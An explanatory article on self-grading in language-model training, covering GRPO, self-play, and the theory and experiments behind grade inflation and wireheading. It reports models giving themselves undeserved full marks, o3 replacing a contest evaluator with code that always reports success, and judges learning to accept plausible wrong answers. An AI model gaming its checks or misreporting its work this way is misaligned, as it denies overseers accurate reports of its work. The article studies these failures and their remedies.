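# Risks when AI agents both set and grade their own tasks

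## How a system comes to set and grade its own tasks

In self-grading, an AI system judges the quality of its own work. Since about 2024, this has become common in the training of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some researchers also let the model write the tasks, so that it practises on its own exercises and is rewarded when it gives its own work a good grade. This provides a nearly endless supply of practice with little human labour. But the grade may not reflect the quality of the work, because nothing outside the model has to confirm it.

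### Reinforcement learning and its three roles

The training method behind all this is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Then the cycle starts again. Many experiments in this field use a version called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the program compares them with one another. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

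advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The formula includes the reward but not what the designers hoped it would measure.

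In this cycle, a Proposer writes the tasks, a Solver attempts them, and a Judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. Papers also use other names for the first two roles, such as Challenger and Reasoner. In self-play, a model or copies of it fill these two roles and learn from the result in both. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play as a loop of proposing, solving and evaluating.

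### One arithmetic problem, from writing to reward

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (three billion parameters) on arithmetic problems that it wrote for itself. They gave it only a short prompt asking for a problem with numbers of up to three digits, plus an instruction not to solve it.

At the start of training, the Proposer wrote 563 + 247 − 189, which equals 621. The Solver, which is the same model under a different prompt, makes four attempts at each problem. Suppose, for illustration, that three attempts give 621 and the fourth, after a borrowing error, gives 631. There is no answer key, so the majority answer, 621, is treated as correct. The three attempts that gave it earn a reward of 1, and the fourth earns 0. The average reward is 0.75, and GRPO's formula gives the three an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth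 about −1.73. The update therefore pushes the model towards 621 and away from 631.

The Proposer gets its own reward, which is 1 if the four attempts partly agree, as they did here, and 0 if they all match or all differ. Four matching answers suggest that the problem was too easy, and four different answers suggest that it was too hard. The training program also updates the Proposer every fifth step, and the problems become more complex. By step 20, the model was writing problems such as 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111.

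Nothing computes the true sum at any point. Accuracy on a separate set of multiplication problems still rose from 79% to 95%, compared with 83% in a control run that rewarded only correct formatting. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) calls majority voting the most common choice when a model rewards itself. It also summarises the theory behind the method, which is that voting pushes the model towards the answer it already gives most often. This helps if that answer is right but hurts otherwise.

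### Grounded and intrinsic rewards

A vote among the model's own answers produces an intrinsic reward, meaning one computed from the model's outputs. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide such rewards into those given for agreement among several attempts and those given for confidence within a single attempt. In both cases, the designer assumes that agreement or confidence goes along with correctness.

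A grounded reward comes from something the model does not control, such as a known answer or the result of running a program. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-play system built around coding puzzles. The Proposer may write a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output that the Solver must predict. Python returns the same output however confident the Solver is and however much its attempts agree.

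A system can still control its own grading when a computer runs the tests, if the system wrote those tests. Chen and colleagues also ran a coding version of their experiment, in which the Solver's reward was the share of five tests that its program passed. A computer ran the tests, but the Proposer had written them, so a wrong test would reward a wrong program.

| Kind of training | Proposer | Solver | Judge |
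|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on human-written tasks | People | The model | An answer key or tests that people supplied |
| Training with an AI judge | People, usually | The model | A second model |
| Self-rewarding training | People or a model | The model | The same model |
| Self-play with a checking program | The model | The model | A program that computes or checks the answer |
| Self-play without one | The model | The model | A vote among the model's answers, or a judge model |

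Real systems can combine features of several rows. In the main runs of *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, for example, the model graded its own answers, but a separate, fixed model wrote the prompts. The last column matters most to whether the grade can be trusted. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the available checks from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself. It reports that demonstrated improvement is greater where the check is stronger. This is a reading of a young literature (three-quarters of the papers date from 2026), not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with how the reward works.

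### Why developers want it

The most obvious reason is cost, since people otherwise have to write the tasks, produce the answers and rank the attempts, and harder tasks require people with more expertise. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) began with 3,200 human-written examples of instructions and answers and 1,630 examples of grading, and used a machine to generate the rest of their training material. They note that some competing models drew on more than a million human annotations. A related worry is supply. Yu and colleagues argue that developers are running out of good sources of human-written data, and self-play would replace a finite stock with a process that can keep running.

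The other reason is that human labels become unreliable once a model works above the level of its graders. Someone comparing two proofs can reward the better one only if they can tell which it is. Yuan and colleagues conclude that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback. A fixed AI judge has a similar limit. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the Solver has exhausted the distinctions such a Judge can draw, more training brings no further signal. *J-Zero* therefore trains the Judge in the same loop as the other two roles.

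This second argument is more troubling. The case for self-grading is strongest when people can no longer tell good work from bad, but then they will also struggle to notice when the system's grades for its own work have drifted.

### From Alice and Bob to language models

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), by Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, gave the idea of a learner that sets its own exercises its present form. It splits one agent into two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice acts in a simulated world and then stops, and Bob must either undo what she did or repeat it. Bob loses reward for every step he takes. Alice's reward is proportional to how much longer Bob takes than she did, and is zero if he is faster. Her best strategy is therefore to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, so the tasks become harder as Bob improves.

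*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI scaled this up to a simulated robot arm at a table. Alice rearranges the objects, and their final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if he succeeds. She also earns 1 point for setting a valid goal and loses 3 if objects end up outside the permitted area. Bob earns 1 point for each object he brings close enough to its target position and angle, and 5 more when everything is in place. The resulting policy could do tasks it wasn't trained on, such as setting a table and stacking blocks.

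This game had two safeguards. Alice had to carry out each task herself, so every goal had at least one solution. The simulator determined success by measuring where the objects lay, so neither player's opinion counted.

A language model playing this game can write a question that is ambiguous or has no answer, and most questions have no outcome that can be measured the way a block's position can. Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues had the model grade its own answers. In 2025, Absolute Zero kept to coding tasks so that answers could still be checked from outside the model. R-Zero, also from 2025, treated the majority answer as correct and rewarded the Proposer most for questions where the Solver gave that answer about half the time, as Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. In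 2026, J-Zero extended the loop to open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer.

### Honest error, reward hacking and wireheading

A self-given grade can be wrong in several ways, which need different remedies. In the simplest case, the Judge applies the intended standard but makes a mistake. In the step-20 problem above, for example, the Solver divided 384 by 104, got roughly 3.69, kept only the 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the four attempts dropped the decimals in the same way, the vote would give the wrong answer full credit.

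Such errors can compound during training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on true answers with training on majority answers. The model trained on majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, and the majority answers became less accurate before its performance fell. When the researchers masked the wrong majority answers, performance stabilised, which is good evidence that those errors caused the decline.

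Reward hacking means gaining reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose a model is trained by majority voting, which rewards each attempt that matches its most common answer, and it drifts into answering 0 to every problem. Every attempt would agree and earn the full reward. The votes would be counted correctly, but agreement would no longer indicate whether an answer was right. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, cite earlier work showing that long training on rewards drawn from a model's own outputs can lead to reward hacking and a collapse in performance.

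In wireheading, the system takes control of the measurement itself. The term goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. They argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better definition of success, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the system cannot access its own reward signal.

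METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR, which evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to solve programming-contest problems. The model wrote a trivial program and replaced the evaluator with code that always reported success. METR uses the broader label, reward hacking, and the score did not feed back into training. The act still fits the narrower definition because o3 changed the evaluator and left the problem unsolved. A model that grades its own work doesn't need to replace an evaluator, because the grade is already part of its output and a high grade is as easy to write as a low one.

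### Forecast markets and the author who resolves

People have a similar arrangement in forecast markets, where traders bet on whether a stated event will happen. In the simplest design, a YES share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects each share to pay 70 cents on average, and so expects to gain by buying at 60 cents or selling at 80. These trades move the price towards the traders' joint estimate, so a price of 70 cents is read as a probability of 70%. Someone eventually has to declare what happened, which determines who gets paid. This decision is called the resolution, and on some sites, including Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally makes it.

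In a self-market, the author might ask, "Will I finish my thesis by Friday?" The author writes the question, does the work and decides the outcome, and so acts as Proposer, Solver and Judge. Suppose the author buys 100 YES shares at 40 cents each, for 40 dollars. The shares pay 100 dollars if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO. The author can collect the 100 dollars by finishing the thesis or, with far less work, by resolving YES on an unfinished draft. If the meaning of "finish" is vague enough, the author can do this without lying outright.

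The comparison has limits, because human authors have reputations to protect and most have motives besides the payout. They may want an accurate forecast, or dislike cheating. METR offers some evidence of how much this matters. It paid people to attempt the same kinds of task as the models, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one person who exploited a task in the way that models do. An early version of o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and in every run of one task from another set. People occasionally cheated in easier ways, such as starting their clock late, so the gap between people and models is probably somewhat narrower than these figures suggest.

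The other difference is repetition. A market author is tempted now and then, and can resist each time. The arithmetic run by Chen and colleagues was tiny by industrial standards, but it still had about 25,600 graded attempts (100 steps, with 64 problems per step and four attempts per problem). If a few attempts in such a run happen to gain reward through a shortcut, even without anyone intending to cheat, the next update makes the shortcut slightly more common, which gives it more chances to earn reward again.

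## Theory: when a better grade is easier to get than better work

Simple arithmetic shows when a self-grading system gains by inflating its grade. Africa and Ting model the simplest case, in which an agent outputs an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1, and receives g as its reward. The designers care about the true quality of y, but the reward doesn't depend on it.

### The dominance lemma

The formal setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts step by step and sees the world only through observations. Here the reward depends on the observation. Honest work can change the observation only by changing the world, as when a better summary earns a better score from an outside grader, but the agent can also change the observation directly by writing g = 1.

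Africa and Ting assume that awarding full marks always yields the maximum reward of 1, that honest work earns at most r on average (with r below 1), and that the agent can award itself full marks at every step. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much the agent values reward one step later.

An agent that always awards itself full marks collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No agent can do better, because no step pays more than 1. Now suppose the agent does one step of honest work and then acts as well as it possibly can. The honest step earns at most r and everything afterwards is worth at most γ/(1 − γ). The difference between the two totals is therefore at least

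1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r

which is above zero. If honest work earns at most 0.7, one honest step costs at least 0.3. With γ = 0 the comparison is 1 against 0.7, and with γ = 0.9 it is 10 against 9.7. Patience makes no difference, because the honest step brings no later benefit that inflation would have forfeited.

Under the lemma, the agent has an incentive to inflate its grade but none to make its answer worse. The reward doesn't depend on y, so an agent that writes g = 1 gets the same reward for a good summary as for nonsense. The gap also closes as r approaches 1, so the incentive to inflate is stronger for models that make more mistakes. A model that gets every sum right loses no reward by grading itself honestly.

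### When inflation is unreliable or risky

Suppose the agent's own grade counts only 10% of the time, and an outside check supplies the true grade otherwise. If the agent can tell which case it is in, it will inflate its grade whenever that grade counts. If it can't, giving itself full marks for work with a true grade of 0.7 still earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 on average, compared with 0.7 for grading honestly. Inflation still raises the average reward because it doesn't lower the reward when the outside check decides. The mixture restores a reason to work well, since nine-tenths of the reward now depends on the quality of the answer.

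A penalty can remove the incentive altogether. Say that checks catch an inflated grade with probability c, and the agent then receives −k instead of 1. Inflating earns 1 − c(1 + k) on average, so honesty pays better when

c > (1 − r)/(1 + k)

With r = 0.7 and k = 0, checks must catch more than 30% of inflated grades. With k = 2, the threshold falls to 10%. For a weaker model with r = 0.2, the threshold under the same penalty is about 27%, so the least reliable models need the most checking. This calculation treats inflation as all or nothing. If a model can raise a grade slightly, from 0.7 to 0.75, the penalty needs to grow with the size of the error. Proper scoring rules provide such a penalty. They are formulas that give forecasters the best expected score when they report what they truly believe.

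Patience matters again if being caught has lasting consequences. If detection ends all future reward, always inflating the grade is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − c)), and always being honest is worth r/(1 − γ). With r = 0.7 and γ = 0.9, honesty is the better policy once the catch rate exceeds about 5%, but with γ = 0.5 the catch rate has to exceed about 43%. If detection only means that someone else does the grading from then on, it doesn't deter inflation, because the agent then earns the 0.7 it would have earned by being honest. In GRPO training as described above, the program scores each attempt separately, with no future reward at stake, so any penalty has to be included in that attempt's score.

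### Earlier theory of wireheading

An agent may also be unsure whether it can alter its own reward signal. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r its average reward if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore tries to use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 77% for r = 0.7 and 56% for r = 0.2. In self-grading, the designers give the agent control over its own reward, so an agent that understood its training would have little doubt that it had this control.

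Ring and Orseau found that changing what the agent wants does not easily help. An agent that pursues a goal will forge observations that show the goal achieved, and one rewarded for correct predictions will feed itself predictable inputs. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because forged observations teach it nothing about the world behind them. These arguments assume the agent has explored enough to suspect that the box exists, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) notes that they are not complete proofs. It proposes defining the agent's aim over its internal model of the world instead of its observations, but someone then has to write that aim down, which is difficult.

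Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the convenience of a reward by treating it as evidence about what is valuable. This alone doesn't stop an agent from forging its reward. In their chess example, the agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing is worth −1 and one-third likely that it is worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. It can lose on purpose and forge a reward of 1. It would then treat the forged reward as proof that losing was good, so it assigns the plan a value of 1.

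Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent take an action only if the probabilities it assigns to the rewards it would then observe match those predicted by its current beliefs about value. The forgery fails this test because it makes a reward of 1 certain, while those beliefs give it a probability of 1/3. Under permitted actions, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the agent's calculation depends only on the state of the world, not on the observed reward. But their theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires an agent with separate, explicit beliefs about rewards and values. A language model trained with GRPO does not give designers two such sets of beliefs to compare.

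### What a training run finds

These results describe agents that choose the best available action. Training instead reinforces whichever sampled attempts scored well. Suppose a model grades three of its attempts at 0.7 and a fourth at 1. GRPO's formula gives the fourth an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. A fourth grade of 0.71 would produce the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread within the group, so it strongly reinforces even slight inflation. But if all four grades are 0.7, every advantage is zero, and these attempts don't train the model to inflate its grades.

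*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this barrier from a simplified model of GRPO, in which a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The paper is about correct solutions beyond a model's reach, but the same barrier would keep a model from learning a form of cheating it never tries. How much protection this gives depends on how rarely the model tries the cheat. In a run of 25,600 attempts, the size of the small arithmetic experiment above, a trick that turns up once in 10,000 attempts has a 92% chance of appearing at least once. A trick that turns up once in a million has a chance of about 2.5%. A model may therefore not discover elaborate tampering in a short run, but the barrier is unlikely to stop it from giving itself undeserved full marks, because full marks are an ordinary grade for a model to write.

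The same analysis predicts that inflation will stop the work from improving but will not make it worse. Let J be the share of correct answers that the Judge passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. If J is above zero, training drives out wrong answers, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. A Judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6, so the model still improves, but more slowly than with a perfect Judge. Inflation moves the Judge towards passing everything, at which point J = 0 and training does not push the model towards either correct or wrong answers.

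Rad and colleagues reproduced the boundary at J = 0 by adding artificial errors to the checks on Python tasks. A self-grading model's errors are unlikely to be as random. If the model reliably passes one kind of wrong answer, training will make that kind more common, which will lower J.

### Choosing the task as well

A system that also writes its own tasks can raise its reward through its choice of tasks, without manipulating the grades. Let p be the Solver's success rate on a task, and assume for now that every grade is correct. If the Proposer's reward is p, it does best with tasks the Solver never fails, such as 1 + 1. If its reward is 1 − p, it does best with tasks the Solver never solves, and impossible or garbled tasks are the easiest of these to write.

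Designers can withhold the reward from tasks where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward of this kind, which pays 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. If the excluded tasks earn zero, the expected reward for a task with success rate p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^k over k attempts. It peaks at a success rate of about 26% for eight attempts and 17% for sixteen, so this reward favours hard tasks, and harder ones as the number of attempts increases.

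Another option is a reward of p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 1/2. *No Regrets* (2024) treats p as the chance of a useful success and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applies the same score to language models.

The formula has a derivation, and its conditions matter. Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider a learner that chooses between a dead end and an action that reaches the goal with probability p*. If it picks the useful action with probability q, its success rate is p = q × p*. Failures earn nothing and cause no update. Each success shifts the learner towards the useful action by an amount proportional to 1 − q, since a learner that nearly always picks it has little left to gain. The expected gain is therefore proportional to

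p(1 − q) = p(1 − p/p*)

This equals p(1 − p) only if a perfect learner would always succeed (p* = 1). The table compares the rewards for five kinds of task.

| Task | p | p* | Pay p | Pay 1 − p | Pay p(1 − p) | Expected learning, p(1 − p/p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable, half mastered | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learnable, still hard | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
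| Guessing a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under p(1 − p), the Proposer earns the maximum reward for asking the Solver to guess a coin flip, although the Solver can learn nothing from it. The reward for a learnable task falls as the Solver masters it, but the reward for a coin flip never falls because p stays at one half. The same is true of questions whose answers depend on missing information. Using p* − p as the reward, where p* is the true ceiling on p, would solve this, but nobody knows p* for a newly written task.

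### When the success rate is itself a self-report

If grades aren't truthful, p(1 − p) no longer even identifies tasks of medium difficulty. A model that also acts as Judge could pass half the attempts at any task, regardless of the answers, and the Proposer would receive the maximum reward.

Replacing the verdict with a vote leaves a similar gap. If a Solver's attempts split evenly between two wrong answers, the vote gives a success rate of one half when the true rate is zero. Votes can also make problems appear too easy. If the Solver answers 0 to every problem, like the model above, a Proposer relying on the vote would get a success rate of 100% and treat the problems as too easy. Rahman and colleagues give a real example of a model answering this way. After 846 steps of majority-vote training, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams in a chemistry problem and then gave 0 as its final answer.

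The Proposer can also corrupt the measurement if it supplies the answer key. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sets the Proposer's reward at 1 minus the Solver's accuracy. It compares runs that measure accuracy against a program's real output with runs that measure it against the output the Proposer supplied. In the second kind of run, a Proposer can submit a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, give the output as 5, and earn the full reward when the Solver correctly answers 4.

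Honest estimates can also mislead. A task with a true success rate of 5% will still show at least one success in four attempts about 19% of the time. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) adds that a predicted rate near one half may only mean that the predictor cannot tell very easy questions from very hard ones. More attempts reduce sampling error, but they do not correct a wrong answer key or a vote for the wrong answer.

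Difficulty is also only a stand-in for usefulness, since the Solver can learn different things from two tasks with the same p. *CompassPlay* therefore rewards the Proposer when training on its task would push the Solver in the same direction as training on a reference task. In a theorem-proving version, the Proposer could see the reference theorem and learned to copy it. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies. The proof checker was sound throughout, so every grade was correct. To counter the copying, *CompassPlay* multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the new statement differed from the original.

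### The case that self-reward can work

By contrast, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers guarantees in favour of self-rewarding. In its setup, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. The model does not fill in a separate grade, so the dominance lemma does not apply directly. In each round the model produces pairs of answers, and the update favours the more probable answer in each pair.

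Their main quantity is κ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer. A model that always gives its favourite a probability of 0.5 has κ = 2, and one that gives it 0.01 has κ = 100. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail badly when κ is large compared with the number of training examples, n. Over T rounds, leaving out logarithmic factors, the chance that the model puts a probability of 1 − δ or less on its favourite answer is at most of the order of

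1/(mδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ ÷ (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the starting value of κ, c is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and m is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely answers. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with each round, and Fu and colleagues take this to explain why self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

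The theorem assumes that c and m stay above zero, and that the family of models being considered contains the ideal result of the update. The assumption about c covers every round, including the start, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the term that remains, so for a given c, more rounds can at most halve the bound.

A larger limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes confident in its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many different mistakes. As it becomes more confident, its accuracy will rise towards 100%. If it still gives the right answer 40% of the time but makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, its accuracy will fall towards zero.

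He and colleagues prove that majority voting has the same effect if the majority answer doesn't change and every update makes it more common. In the idealised version, each round multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. With β = 1, the common mistake rises from 45% to 69%, 86% and then 94% over three rounds. Real updates move the model only part of the way. Developers can filter out doubtful votes or step in before a wrong majority takes hold, but as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

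Self-reward therefore needs a model whose most common answer to a problem is usually right, even if many of its attempts are wrong. If a model answers correctly in 45% of attempts but its most common answer is right on 60% of the problems, then under this theory self-reward can raise its accuracy on those problems to 60% at most. This calculation treats each problem separately, but training a real model on one problem also changes its answers to others.

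## Experiments in which a model's own verdict is its reward

In a successful early experiment with self-given rewards, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B, a large model from Meta, both to answer prompts and to grade the answers. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and marked each one out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Each answer's score was the average of three such marks. The researchers then trained the model on each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely and the other less likely. The updated model answered the next batch of prompts and graded those answers.

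Yuan and colleagues report three iterations, but the first was ordinary training on human-written examples, so the model trained on its own grades only in the other two. Over those two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. Its grading also improved. When it ranked pairs of answers, it agreed with human rankings 78.7% of the time before the self-rewarded rounds and 81.7% afterwards. Training on human examples of grading had earlier produced a larger gain, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

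Nothing in the loop checked whether an answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same two rounds. The average answer more than doubled in length. Graders tend to rate longer answers more highly, so length may explain part of the higher win rate. Even at the end, only 43% of the answers that the model gave full marks were ones people had ranked first. In their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers agreed with GPT-4 that the model had improved, but they left open whether reward hacking could occur.

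*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on the smaller Llama 3 8B and added a control on answer length. The win rate rose from 22.9% for the original model to 35.5% after four rounds, though the fourth round added only 0.6 points. The average answer length barely changed, so length cannot explain all of the gain.

This design limits grade inflation. DPO needs a preferred answer and a rejected one, and Yuan and colleagues discarded pairs with equal marks, so a model that gave everything full marks would have produced no training data. Training also did not reward the model for giving high grades, so it could gain from inflated grades only by writing answers that it overrated.

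### Paying the model the grade it writes

Africa and Ting removed that protection and made the grade itself the reward, which is the case their dominance lemma covers. They compared three conditions. In the control condition, an outside score sets the reward. In the second, the model also grades its own answer, but the outside score still sets the reward. In the third, the model's grade is the reward. The second and third conditions use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the model's grade as its reward. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds per run on single-digit arithmetic, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on summarising news articles in one sentence.

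The effect was largest in summarisation. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward reached about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Accuracy here is a ROUGE score, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, not the proportion of summaries that were good.

Grade inflation on this task was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not affect the reward. More than half of the inflation was therefore present without any incentive, and letting the grade set the reward added the other 0.37. If accuracy without the incentive was near the control's 0.20, about 0.2 of this increase came from higher grades and about 0.15 from lower accuracy.

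The lemma does not predict the fall in accuracy, since it gives the model no incentive to write worse answers. A likely cause is that each update covered both the answer and the grade. The program reinforced any summary, good or bad, that came before a high grade, so the summaries could drift.

Inflation was milder on the clearer tasks. It was about 0.20 on film reviews when the grade set the reward, and near zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic when the grade didn't affect the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work promises less reward on an ambiguous task, so the model turns earlier in training to the certain reward of giving itself full marks. Two other explanations also fit. No grade can exceed 1, so a task on which the model scores 0.05 leaves much more room for inflation than one on which it scores 0.8. ROUGE also gives low scores to decent summaries that use different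 words, so some of the apparent inflation may be fair grading. This second problem affects comparisons between tasks much more than comparisons between conditions on the same task.

A model can also inflate its grades while it learns. Mistral did so on arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75. The experiment is good evidence that the effect exists, but it used only two small models and 100 examples per task, so it is weak evidence about the effect's size in larger models.

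### A hidden answer key

A model that gains nothing from giving high grades may still learn to write answers that receive them. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 maths questions. The same model then acted as Judge, accepting or rejecting each answer without an answer key, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer the accepted ones.

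Zhou compared the model's final answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with the known solutions, which were not shown to the Judge or used in training. After two rounds, the Judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy had stayed at about 0.20. The Judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, but contained faulty arithmetic.

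Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose, making the model answer in a fixed format with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so that there would be many errors to misjudge. In a control run that used the same training method but took the reward from the answer key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the Judge's reward caused the inflation. Accuracy rose by only 0.03 in the control run, so there was little to learn in this format under any reward. The flat accuracy under the Judge's reward is therefore weaker evidence against self-grading than the rising pass rate.

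The gap between the pass rate a model judges itself to have and its true pass rate can widen without any training. In a coding test, a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and picked the one it judged best. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

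Zhou also gave the wrong answers from the maths experiment to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the Solver) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

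The 55% figure comes from one of three training runs, which averaged 65%. Zhou's explanation is that judges without an answer key respond to how plausible an answer looks, and that training makes the wrong answers look more plausible to all such judges. Of 255 answers that all three judges newly accepted after training, 117 had been accepted by none of them before.

Shared errors are only part of the problem, however. Even if the three judges had made independent mistakes after training, they would have jointly accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). A unanimous vote offers little protection when two of the three judges each accept about nine wrong answers in ten. Before training, independent mistakes would have let through only about 24% of wrong answers, but the judges jointly accepted 44%, so they already tended to accept the same ones.

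Using the panel's verdict as the reward did not help either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share that a fourth judge accepted, which took no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Answering before judging

In Zhou's experiment, the Judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the instructions told it to recompute the solution and reject doubtful answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one on the page. The model and the visible answer were the same in both cases. Zhou concludes that the Judge could solve the problems but anchored on the answer in front of it.

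The remedy relies on the Judge reaching its own answer independently and accepting only an exact match. Such a Judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets such problems wrong. The Judge in this experiment solved about 93% of the problems when working alone, so the limit is about 7%. Its 71.9% rate of accepting wrong answers is far above that, so its supposed recomputation cannot have been independent of the answer it saw.

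The same rule also worked as a training reward. Zhou had the Judge solve each problem without seeing the Solver's answer, then gave a reward when the two answers matched. Across three runs, the Judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, and it changed only slightly more when the reward came from the answer key.

But this Judge had a large advantage, because the Solver was the same model with its reasoning switched off. The Solver got 20% of answers right, while the Judge got 93%. In ordinary self-grading both roles have similar abilities, and a model that gets most problems wrong gains little from consulting its own answer. In Zhou's coding tests, when judges wrote their own solutions first, the gap after choosing among 16 programs fell from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with eight billion parameters, but rose from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose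 own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it can't be used for essays or most advice.

### How large the gap can become

Zhou states that the damage, measured as the pass rate minus accuracy, is at most 1 − accuracy. Because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, this limit holds for any judge at any time, and no experiment could refute it. Zhou tests a version that uses the accuracy measured before training. This version could fail only if training made the model less accurate.

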